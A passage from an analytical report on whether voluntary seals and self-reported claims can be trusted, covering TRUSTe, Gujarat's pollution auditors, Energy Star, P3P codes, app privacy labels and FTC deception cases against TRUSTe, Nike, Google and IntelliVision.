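|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
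| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal failed as a sign of trustworthiness because untrustworthy sites were more likely to carry it than trustworthy ones. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it (874 of 516,183), compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). Nearly 95% of certified sites were still trustworthy, so a visitor who relied on the seal would usually have come to no harm, but choosing a popular site without it would have been slightly safer.

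The raw figures overstate the difference between similar sites with and without the seal. When Edelman adjusted for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org, the gap narrowed a little. He then looked only at "complex" sites, which had sign-up forms or downloads, because a simple page has fewer ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The gap narrowed further but was still statistically significant. His estimate implies that a complex site with a 5% chance of being untrustworthy without the seal would have had about a 7% chance with it.

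TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. Edelman found its old member lists in an internet archive and checked how SiteAdvisor rated the sites on them. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. (This is a different sample from the one behind the 5.4% figure, which covers only members among the most visited sites.)

The absence of untrustworthy members in 1998 is weak evidence, because even at the general rate of 2.5%, a group of 28 sites would probably have included no more than one. The later figures are stronger evidence, since membership grew by only 6% from January 2000 to January 2006 while the number of untrustworthy members doubled, from 26 to 53. But Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. Some of the worst early members may have shut down before the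 tests, which would make the early years look too good.

### TRUSTe's objections

The main limitation of Edelman's study is that, as TRUSTe argued, SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. SiteAdvisor mostly measured spam and spyware. TRUSTe's rules for websites did not restrict the software a site offered or the number of emails it sent, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answers that ordinary visitors take a seal as a general sign of good business practices. He is probably right, but this means he tested sites against what the seal led visitors to expect, which was more than TRUSTe had promised to check.

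In an earlier study cited by Edelman, Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified ones.

Edelman also had a conflict of interest, which he disclosed. He was on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a for-profit company that rated the safety of websites. TRUSTe said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe, as an accreditation programme, "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". That description of its own bias is close to what TRUSTe's critics had said. An overly strict test alone would not explain the gap between sites with and without the seal, because SiteAdvisor applied the same test to both.

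TRUSTe also responded to the four members that Edelman had singled out:

- Direct Revenue made advertising software that was known to install itself without permission and disguise itself as a printer driver. TRUSTe said the company had left the programme, but Edelman calculated that it had been a member for at least eight months.
- MaxMoolah offered "free" gifts, and giving it an email address brought in 485 messages a week. It had also left, after more than a year.
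- Webhancer made software that tracked people's browsing, and Edelman had often seen it install itself without permission. TRUSTe said Webhancer was still certified and would have to submit its software to a new programme for downloads.
- FunWebProducts moved a browser's address bar so that people searched when they meant to visit a site. TRUSTe said the company had never been certified and was on the member list because of a database error.

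The last answer could have affected the statistics, because the list also included six sister sites of FunWebProducts. But even if all seven sites were among Edelman's 50 untrustworthy members, removing them would leave 43 out of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly double the rate for other sites.

### How fees make a certifier lenient

Edelman blames TRUSTe's laxity on certifier capture. A certifier can be captured by its honest customers as well as its dishonest ones, even if nobody there wants to protect crooks. If all of TRUSTe's members had paid the same fee in January 2006, expelling every untrustworthy one would have cost it only 3.4% of its fee income. Finding them would have cost much more, because TRUSTe would also have had to examine the other 1,500 properly, and some honest members might have left over the extra trouble.

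TRUSTe was still a nonprofit at the time of Edelman's study, so a certifier without shareholders can have this problem too. It paid its staff with money from its members. Some of its founders were disappointed. Esther Dyson called it "a little too corporate" and said it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations. In October 1999, three months after the FTC endorsed private seals, the EFF told the agency that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation.

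BBBOnLine shows that a certifier can take fees and still be selective. It belonged to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American network of local organisations that handle complaints about businesses, and it charged up to $7,000 a year for its privacy seal. Applicants had to join their local BBB, have a satisfactory record of dealing with complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on their privacy policies and practices.

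Of the 287 sites with BBBOnLine's privacy seal, 3 were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the general rate. The difference was not statistically significant. Among complex sites, Edelman estimated that certified sites did worse, but this result was not significant either. He concludes that the seal had positive but limited value, though his figures leave it uncertain whether the seal was informative. They do show clear adverse selection at TRUSTe.

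BBBOnLine's strictness kept its privacy programme small. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It then closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had wanted to take part. TRUSTe, which was more lenient, stayed in business. BBB's other seal, for reliability, involved less scrutiny and had about 50,000 members. Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than sites with the privacy seal.

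### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe said on its website that it recertified members every year, but between 2006 and January 2013 it failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, objected that TRUSTe had told the FTC as well as consumers that it was doing the annual reviews.

The FTC also accused TRUSTe of letting its members misrepresent it as a nonprofit. While it was a nonprofit, TRUSTe had required members to say so in their privacy policies. It became a for-profit company in July 2008 and announced the change to its clients and in a press release. But it kept recertifying some members who had not updated the wording, and a few still called it a nonprofit in the autumn of 2013. The error was useful to TRUSTe because people may trust a certifier more if they think it is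 not trying to make money.

TRUSTe (2014) responded that it had missed less than 10% of its scheduled reviews, and that all of those involved clients with multi-year agreements. In SecurityWeek's *TRUSTe to Pay $200,000 Under Agreement With FTC*, its chief executive, Chris Babel, added that over 90% of these clients had signed two-year contracts, so TRUSTe had reviewed most of them every other year.

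This is a reasonable point about scale. If both sides' figures are right, TRUSTe carried out more than 9,000 reviews in the same period. But the missed reviews were the ones TRUSTe had the least incentive to do. A client halfway through a two-year contract was already committed, so reviewing it would have cost TRUSTe money without bringing in more revenue.

TRUSTe settled without admitting or denying the charges. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order* (2015), it paid $200,000 and may not misrepresent how, or how often, it reviews its members. It also had to send the FTC sworn reports for ten years on how it assessed the members of its children's privacy programme. The order lasts until at least March 2035. When the FTC announced the settlement, each breach of such an order could cost up to $16,000.

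The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC classed it as disgorgement, the return of gains from wrongdoing, and did not mean it as a punishment. Returning the gains does not deter a certifier that has a fair chance of escaping notice, and in this case nobody acted for years. The threat of $16,000 penalties gave TRUSTe a stronger reason to behave after the settlement, but the order did not cover other certifiers.

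The FTC's charges concerned what TRUSTe had said about itself and its reviews. The agency did not try to establish whether TRUSTe's members deserved their seals, including those that had missed a review and those that had passed one.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

If the trouble is that firms choose and pay their own checkers, an obvious remedy is to stop them from doing so. The best test of this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to change how factory auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

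Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants had been required to submit an annual audit of their emissions. Each plant hired its own auditor, though the rules included several safeguards. An audit team could inspect at most 15 plants a year, an auditing firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors for filing false reports.

Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time), but the researchers estimated that a proper audit, with three visits a year and laboratory tests, would cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

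The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
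- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of these plants so the researchers could compare the two systems.

Auditors hired by the plants they inspected reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot) in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Most of the auditors had apparently invented a figure that would pass without looking suspiciously good. They even gave ordinary passing figures to some of the cleanest plants, probably because it was cheaper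 to make up a figure than to take a measurement.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants were false passes. The changes reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some cheating continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just within the particulate limit, when the true figure was 14%.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new one, which changed how they got the job and who paid them. This is the experiment's most useful result for the debate about certifiers, because it shows that the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors.

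### Cleaner plants, and what made the difference

The researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at plants outside the new system contributed a lot to the result. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate roughly in half, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

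The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power less than 10% of the time when the plant was over the limit by less than half, but over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when audits were honest.

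Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost society $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The best clue is that the pollution levels auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Surprise checks may also work by themselves. At plants that still hired their own auditors, audit firms became more accurate after one of their readings had recently been checked.

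The researchers argue that each change would be weak without the others. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could take the extra money and keep inventing figures. If someone checked their work but plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract customers. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

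Gujarat's regulator has required auditors to be assigned at random since 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the four economists' research network. The regulator also requires someone to double-check the auditors' work.

In August 2025 India introduced national rules for environmental auditors. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment and bars auditors from having family or financial ties to the firms they audit. However, it left the payment of fees to later guidelines, and another rule lets auditors take work assigned by the firm itself, which seems to contradict random assignment. Mongabay India (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be nobody to act on an accurate report.

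### Would the remedy work for voluntary seals?

A company that runs a seal could copy most of the Gujarat system. It would pool its members' payments in a common fund, assign them reviewers at random, and have other reviewers repeat a fifth of the checks. But the company would still depend on its members' fees, so someone else would have to control the fund and the assignments.

A harder problem is that websites can leave a seal program. Gujarat's plants legally had to submit an audit and could lose their water and electricity if they didn't. About 30% of the plants in the experiment still submitted no report in a given year, some because they said the rule did not apply to them. A website that dislikes its reviewer can drop the seal or buy a more lenient one. A strict program might still be informative about the few sites that stayed, but it could end up as small as BBBOnLine's.

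The checks also have to be repeatable. Two competent inspectors should get similar results when they measure the smoke from the same boiler or count the emails a website sends. They could more easily disagree about whether a company uses personal data fairly or whether an AI system is aligned, and a certifier that gave the wrong answer could then defend it as a difference of opinion.

Edelman suggests two remedies that would still let firms choose their certifier. Certifiers could be held liable for their worst mistakes if they failed to take reasonable care, so that wrongly certifying a site might cost them more than the fee they earned. Regulators could also collect and publish complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. Publishing complaints would be cheaper, and it would have let outsiders judge whether all 3,416 complaints to TRUSTe deserved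 the same answer.

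## Self-reported labels put to the test

TRUSTe at least promised to review its members. With many other labels, an outside body writes the standard and then takes each firm's word that it complies. Such claims can still be precise enough for outsiders to disprove, and outsiders have tried to do so with the Energy Star label on appliances, the privacy codes that websites used to send to browsers, and the privacy labels in app stores.

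### A gas-powered alarm clock earns an Energy Star

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy. By 2009, more than 2,400 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 models, usually by exceeding the federal efficiency minimum by 10 to 25%. The label was worth money as well as goodwill because Congress had just provided nearly $300 million for rebates on labeled appliances.

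For most kinds of product, a manufacturer submitted the model's energy figures to Energy Star and certified that they were true. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested how the program handled false submissions. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), its investigators invented four manufacturers that had only websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected 2 and had not answered about the other 3 when the test ended.

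In *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, one of the investigators told Graham that the team began with ordinary products and tried odder ones when those passed without any real scrutiny. The oddest product to pass was an 18-inch-high gas-powered alarm clock called "Black Gold". Officials said that probably nobody had read the description, because the software flagged products for human review only if the energy figures looked wrong. Officials also certified an "air cleaner" whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

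Officials noticed that a dehumidifier seemed too efficient to be true. They emailed the fake manufacturer to ask if the efficiency figure was right, and certified the product after the manufacturer said it was.

Only 4 of the 20 products needed independent verification. The investigators claimed that a particular testing body had approved a ventilating fan. Officials asked that body, learned that it had never tested the fan, and rejected the application. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked results from an accredited laboratory. But when the investigators left out the safety file number for the air cleaner, officials accepted an emailed assurance instead of contacting the laboratory. Officials never responded to the application for the fourth product, a string of lights.

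GAO showed that a cheat could easily get the label, but not that many manufacturers cheated. In 2009 the EPA's inspector general had tested 60 Energy Star products and found that nearly all of them met the standard. Most were from established companies with reputations to protect, and some manufacturers also tested their competitors' products. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy ordered the company to remove the label from some of them, although LG disputed the testing method in court. These checks would not have stopped a company that existed only as a website and a mailbox.

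The agencies were already planning stricter checks when GAO issued its report. Since 2011, manufacturers have needed test results from an EPA-recognized laboratory and approval from an independent certifier before they can use the label. Certifiers also retest some models every year, and the EPA publishes a list of those that lose the label. Manufacturers still pay the certifiers, which carries risks, but they can no longer get a label for an untested product.

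In 2016 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reported that some televisions turned off their energy-saving features when the owner changed the picture settings. The official test used the default settings, so a laboratory could measure a television correctly and still underestimate the energy it would use in many homes.

### Privacy codes that browsers believed

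The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web standard published in 2002, was meant to save people from reading privacy policies. A website could send the visitor's browser a "compact policy", a string of short codes describing what it did with cookies, the small files that sites use to recognize visitors. For example, TEL meant the site used the data for telemarketing, and NID meant it collected nothing that could identify anyone.

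Microsoft's Internet Explorer acted on these codes. By default, it rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, if they came without a compact policy. It also rejected them if the policy showed that the third party collected identifying information without giving people a choice. A site might not work properly if its cookies were blocked, so its owners had a strong reason to send codes that the browser would accept.

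As early as 2002, Lorrie Cranor, one of the designers of P3P, objected on a P3P mailing list to a proposal for a compact policy that would get past the browser's filter. The policy would contain an extra code, ignored by the browser, that "basically means 'just kidding'" (Cranor, 2002).

Eight years later, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. Their software checked for invalid codes, missing required codes, and contradictory codes, such as a claim to store nothing alongside a claim to store data indefinitely. It found at least one error in 34% of the policies. Six domains that hosted many sites accounted for 40% of the faulty policies, and the error rate fell to 24% when the researchers grouped the sites by domain.

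These figures cover only policies with formal errors, so they miss policies that were correctly written but false. The researchers also examined 30 sites that used one popular string of codes with no formal errors. Half had no human-readable privacy policy, and none of the policies at the other half properly matched the codes.

Internet Explorer would have accepted 99% of the policies. It checked only for objectionable combinations of codes, ignored codes it did not recognize, and did not check for required ones. A site that disclosed nothing about its data practices therefore passed more easily than one that described them honestly. Amazon's policy consisted of the meaningless code AMZN, and Facebook's policy in 2009 was the single word HONK.

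Some errors were obvious typos, such as OPT for OTP. Others were copied. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid string of three codes to site owners whose cookies the browser was mistakenly blocking, and 2,756 sites in the sample used it. Another 4,360 used the string the researchers had examined by hand, which a technology blog had recommended as a way to get past the filter.

Leon and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from administrators who wanted to avoid the filter and did not consider whether their codes were accurate. Someone who pasted in three codes to make a login page work may never have thought of them as a statement about privacy. That is more like carelessness than lying, but the browser received false information either way. TRUSTe apparently wasn't checking the codes either, since 134 of the 391 sites with both its seal and a compact policy had errors.

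The researchers thought that if Internet Explorer rejected faulty policies, companies would correct them but might then make errors that were harder to detect. Microsoft instead removed support for P3P from its browsers in Windows 10. By then, Google had been sending a compact policy that began "This is not a P3P policy!"

### What app developers fill in

Apple introduced privacy labels to its App Store in December 2020, and Google added a similar "data safety" section to its Play store in 2022. App Store developers choose from 32 kinds of data, such as precise location or email address. They state what they use each one for, whether they link it to the user's identity and whether they use it to track people. Google's form covers 38 kinds of data, and developers must say whether they collect each one and whether they share it with third parties.

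Both companies hold developers responsible for everything in their apps, including software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made components for advertising, payments or crash reports. An SDK can send data to its maker without the developer's knowledge.

Apple officially stated that it had not verified the labels, according to *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022), a study of iPhone apps. Google does some checking. It reviews the forms when it approves apps, and *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026) found developers discussing messages in which Google said it had detected undeclared data leaving the phone.

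### How often the labels are wrong

The easiest way to check a label is to compare it with the developer's privacy policy. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) used a language model to do this for 6,051 Android apps, and *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) did it for 7,770 popular games and 1,711 other apps. A mismatch shows that the label and the policy are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The comparison also can't detect anything that both the label and the policy omit.

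Researchers can also inspect an app's code to see which data it could access, although some of that code may never run. Silva and colleagues estimated that the games' labels disclosed 36.4% of the potential uses of sensitive data found in the code, while the privacy policies disclosed 66.8%.

The most direct method is to run the app and record what it does. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, had software tap through nearly 5,000 Android apps while they recorded network traffic and requests for personal data. The newest study, *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026), tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset for 20 minutes each. Such a test can prove that an app sends certain data, but it can miss data that the app sends only after the test ends.

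| Study | Apps tested | What counted as a mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro apps | Traffic that the app's label, policy or built-in privacy file did not properly disclose | 58% of apps |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 Android apps | A kind of data on which the label and the policy disagreed | About a third of entries; over 90% of apps |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 Android games and 1,711 other apps | A label inconsistent with the policy | 53% of games; 61% of other apps |
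| Arkalakis and colleagues | Nearly 5,000 Android apps, tested up to September 2023 | Data that the app accessed or sent but the label omitted | 81% of apps |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 iPhone apps | Traffic whose data or purpose did not match the label | 67% of apps |

The highest figure, the share of apps with at least one mismatch, is the least informative because Khatun and Bello compared 28 entries for each app. If their model misjudged 5% of entries at random, it would find at least one false mismatch in about three-quarters of the apps whose label and policy agreed. The finding that about a third of the entries disagreed is less sensitive to such errors.

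The figure of 81% depends on a strict definition of collection. Arkalakis and colleagues counted data that an app uses only on the phone, which Google does not require developers to declare. They argue that Google's exemptions are loopholes, and they may be right, but developers who used them were following the rules. Their figure for data that apps sent without declaring it as shared was 44%. This may also include some permitted omissions, because Google also exempts data sent to companies that process it on the developer's behalf.

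Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels already disagreed with their policies, so the 67% figure does not describe iPhone apps in general.

The Vision Pro figure of 58% covers three documents, only one of which is the label. It is a share of all the apps, including 77 that sent no data during the test. Among the 247 that did, 76% had at least one violation. The clearest failures were the 64 apps, about a fifth of the total, that sent data they did not collect according to their labels. This is probably the best recent measure of plainly false labels, though it comes from a small and unusual market.

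### Mistakes, carelessness and lies

Developers both under-report and over-report the data their apps collect, which suggests that they aren't mainly trying to look good. *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, by Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, found both problems across 1.1 million Android apps. A smaller study, *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024), reports that the developers of Signal, a messaging app known for protecting privacy, under-reported what it collected, while Instagram's over-reported. Over-reporting is hard to explain as an attempt to impress users. Some of it may be caution, since Google is more likely to reject an app for declaring too little than too much.

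SDK makers cause many of the errors. Xiao and colleagues read the instructions that 18 SDK makers gave developers for filling in Apple's label, and found that 14 sets were incomplete, wrong or vague. The analytics SDK Flurry collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its instructions did not tell developers to declare location, so a developer who followed them would have published a false label.

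Studies of developers confirm that many are confused. In "Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels" (2022), Tianshi Li and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps and found that some did not understand the privacy terms. Khedkar and colleagues surveyed 41 Android developers and read 172 online discussions about Google's form. The most common subject, in 38% of the discussions, was data collected by other companies' code. Most respondents felt they knew what their app collected but were less sure how to report it. One recalled that Google had rejected an app because its form did not mention that Google's own map component collected users' locations.

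However, 37% of the respondents said they did not sort their app's data into Google's categories. Some believed they collected nothing, and one wrote, "My app is simple, so no need to care about this". As with the copied P3P codes, this is neither an honest attempt at accuracy nor a deliberate lie. It is unsurprising when checking an app thoroughly takes work and an inaccurate label usually has no consequences for the developer.

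Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of the mismatches to the apps' own code rather than to SDKs, and developers presumably understood the code they had written. When Xiong and colleagues reported violations to 119 Vision Pro developers, only 10 replied and 2 agreed to improve their disclosures. Several others argued that broad categories such as "usage data" already covered what they sent. One made this argument about a device identifier, which Apple requires developers to declare separately.

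The developer studies probably understate how much mislabeling is deliberate. Developers who lie on their labels are unlikely to admit it in a survey, and those who ask for help online are at least trying to get their labels right. The studies therefore show that confusion is common, but not that deceit is rare. Researchers could measure deceit by telling a random sample of developers exactly what was wrong with their labels and counting how many corrected them.

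Tools can help developers who are confused about what to declare. For example, *Matcha* (2024) presents a plug-in that helps them work it out while they write the code. Penalties are more useful against developers who lie, and might also persuade careless ones to install the plug-in.

### What the testers could and could not see

All these tests were possible because the firms had made measurable claims and the testers did not need the firms' permission or money. GAO's investigators had to hide their identities, since officials would surely have read the alarm clock's description if they had known who was sending it. The P3P researchers could collect their evidence just by visiting websites, and they could use the published standard to identify codes that contradicted each other.

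Access was harder on the Vision Pro because Apple gives outsiders no way to test its apps automatically. Xiong and colleagues had to build a mechanism to press the headset's buttons and a device that emulated a Bluetooth mouse. Apple reproduced their findings after they reported them, so it could evidently have run similar tests itself, with much less trouble, before it published the labels.

Researchers could not check some claims even with full access to the product. A laboratory can measure all the electricity a refrigerator uses, but much of what a privacy label describes happens on the company's servers. Xiao and colleagues therefore did not try to check whether companies linked data to users' identities. They point out that Apple's Contacts and News apps both collect a device identifier, but that Apple says it links the identifier to the user's identity only in News. Someone watching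 the data leave the phone could not tell which app's identifier was linked.

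## When a voluntary claim becomes legally enforceable

When Xiong and colleagues told 119 app developers that their privacy disclosures were wrong, only 10 replied. A regulator with the same evidence could have taken the developers to court. No general American law requires a company to call itself fair, private or safe. But a company that does so is making a claim to consumers, and Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The states have similar laws.

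### What counts as deception

The FTC (1983) told Congress in a letter that a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to show that the company actually misled anyone or meant to.

The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement gives, so small print may not correct a false headline. If reasonable people could read an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false reading. But the seller is not liable for every unreasonable reading. The FTC's example is the few people who may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

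Materiality is usually easy to show. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and treats claims about health and safety the same way.

A claim can also be deceptive when nobody has shown it to be false. Since the 1970s the FTC has held that a company making a factual claim implies it has a reasonable basis for doing so. A company that calls its software unbiased without testing it has therefore misled people about its evidence, even if the software later turns out to be unbiased.

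The FTC is more reluctant to act when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because sellers who want repeat customers have little reason to lie. Buyers cannot judge ethical claims, so by the FTC's reasoning these claims need more policing than claims about taste or comfort.

### Why vague claims are safer

The FTC generally ignores puffery, the exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. It also ignores honest opinions if people understand whose opinion they are hearing. But when a company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, the FTC disagreed because the phrase gave extra credibility to the company's other wild claims.

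Courts have been lenient with companies over their statements about ethics. Hewlett-Packard promoted its code of conduct after a spying scandal, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, then resigned over breaches of that code. Shareholders sued for fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017, calling such a code "inherently aspirational". This was a securities case, but a court could reason the same way about a motto on a website. The parties in the suit over Google's motto settled before any court decided the question.

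Rebecca Tushnet (2019), a law professor at Harvard, criticizes the doctrine of puffery. She notes that elsewhere in advertising law, almost any court will grant relief if a claim deceives 25% of consumers. Judges often dismiss a claim as puffery without asking for a survey, so they may be excusing phrases that a quarter of the public believes.

The invented pairs below show what a company gains by choosing the vaguer wording.

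| Vague wording | Precise wording | Evidence that would disprove the precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| We take your privacy seriously | We delete recordings after 30 days | A recording from day 31 |
| Responsibly made | An outside inspector visited every factory this year | One factory with no inspection report |
| Our AI treats everyone fairly | Error rates for men and women differ by less than one percentage point | A test that finds a difference of three points |
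| Safety comes first | We finish our safety tests before we release a model | A test report dated after the release |

This affects honest companies as well as dishonest ones. Suppose precise wording would earn a company 10 and vague wording 8. The company intends to keep its word but has a 5% chance of failing and paying a penalty of 100. The precise wording would then earn it 5 on average, so its lawyers will recommend the vague wording. Raising the penalty deters more liars but also gives honest companies more reason to be vague, unless buyers learn to reward precision.

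### Nike's statements about its factories

In 1996 and 1997 Nike responded to reports of sweatshops in its Asian supply chain with press releases and letters to newspapers and university sports directors. It said the workers earned on average twice the local minimum wage and were protected from physical and sexual abuse. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998, alleging that these and other statements were false. His evidence included an inspection for Nike in which the accountants Ernst & Young had found unsafe levels of solvent in the air and illegally long hours at a Vietnamese factory.

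The courts never examined the evidence. Nike argued that it had been taking part in a public debate. The US Constitution protects many false statements made in public debate, but not false advertising. According to FIRE's *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*, two Californian courts agreed with Nike. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. According to Proskauer's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2003), the court reasoned that Nike was a business addressing a commercial audience and making factual claims about its own operations to sell its products. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed it without a ruling.

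Nike settled in September 2003 by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a factory-monitoring group it already belonged to. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (2003) reports that the money was for workplace programs over three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Nike Settles Lawsuit Over Labor Claims* gives Nike's annual revenue as $10.7 billion, so the settlement equaled about 75 minutes of sales. But the settlement left the California ruling in place, and companies there can still face lawsuits over what they say about their own conduct.

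PRovoke Media's *Nike settlement leaves corporate speech in limbo* argues that companies will stop reporting on their social efforts if every claim may lead to a lawsuit. Nike's decision not to publish its next corporate responsibility report is some evidence for this. However, Nike resumed reporting in 2005 and added a list of its suppliers' factories, which made its claims much easier to check.

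Kasky, who claimed no loss of his own, could not bring the same case today. In 2004 California's voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law, the statute he used, to people who have lost money or property.

### Google and an industry code

In 2011 and 2012 Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that they did not need to opt out of its advertising cookies, because Safari's default setting had the same effect. The FTC alleged that Google used an exception in that setting to place a temporary cookie, which led Safari to accept Google's other advertising cookies. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, had documented the workaround by examining what Google's advertisements did in the browser.

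The FTC also alleged that Google had broken an industry code. Google had said it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group whose members must disclose how they collect data. A trade group would normally deal with such a breach itself, but Google had settled an earlier FTC case in 2011 over its social network Buzz. According to JD Supra's *Google settles further privacy claims*, Google had promised in that settlement not to misrepresent its compliance with outside privacy programs. A breach of the voluntary code could therefore also violate a legal order.

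Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order. It denied any violation, and one of the five commissioners voted against the settlement for that reason. In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012), the majority replied that such a large penalty would show other companies that the agency enforced its orders. The penalty equaled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue, which was $37.9 billion.

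The earlier settlement mattered because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order, as it did against TRUSTe, and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. A company therefore risks little more from the FTC than embarrassment and legal fees the first time it makes a false ethical claim.

### False claims of membership

The FTC has brought dozens of cases over Safe Harbor, which ran from 2000 to 2015, and its successor, Privacy Shield, two programs for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. Companies joined by certifying to the US Department of Commerce each year that they followed a set of privacy principles. The department published a list of members, so anyone could check a company's claim to be one.

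In January 2014 twelve companies, including the file-sharing firm BitTorrent and three American football teams, settled FTC charges that they had claimed to be current members of Safe Harbor after letting their certifications lapse. In 2017 the FTC brought its first Privacy Shield cases, against three companies that had said they took part but had never finished applying. All fifteen companies paid nothing and accepted orders not to misrepresent their membership in privacy programs.

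The FTC's cases over lapsed certificates were easy to prove because the evidence was a public list, but they revealed little about whether companies protected anyone's data. The FTC noted in 2014 that a lapsed certificate did not necessarily mean a company had broken the privacy principles. A company that renewed its certificate on time but ignored the principles was much less likely to get caught.

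False claims of Safe Harbor membership seem to have been common even though they were easy to detect. Chris Connolly's "The US Safe Harbor – Fact or Fiction?" (2008) found 206 organizations that falsely claimed to be members. The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor case the following year.

### A claim of "zero" bias

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for uses such as home security. It advertised that the software had zero gender or racial bias and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It also said that it had trained the software on millions of faces and that a photo or video could not fool the software. In December 2024 the FTC accused the company of lacking evidence for these claims.

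Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* describes the evidence. IntelliVision had used images of only about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. It had also submitted its software to NIST, the US standards agency, whose tests showed that accuracy varied between demographic groups. The latest version did not rank in the top 100 on one standard measure of errors.

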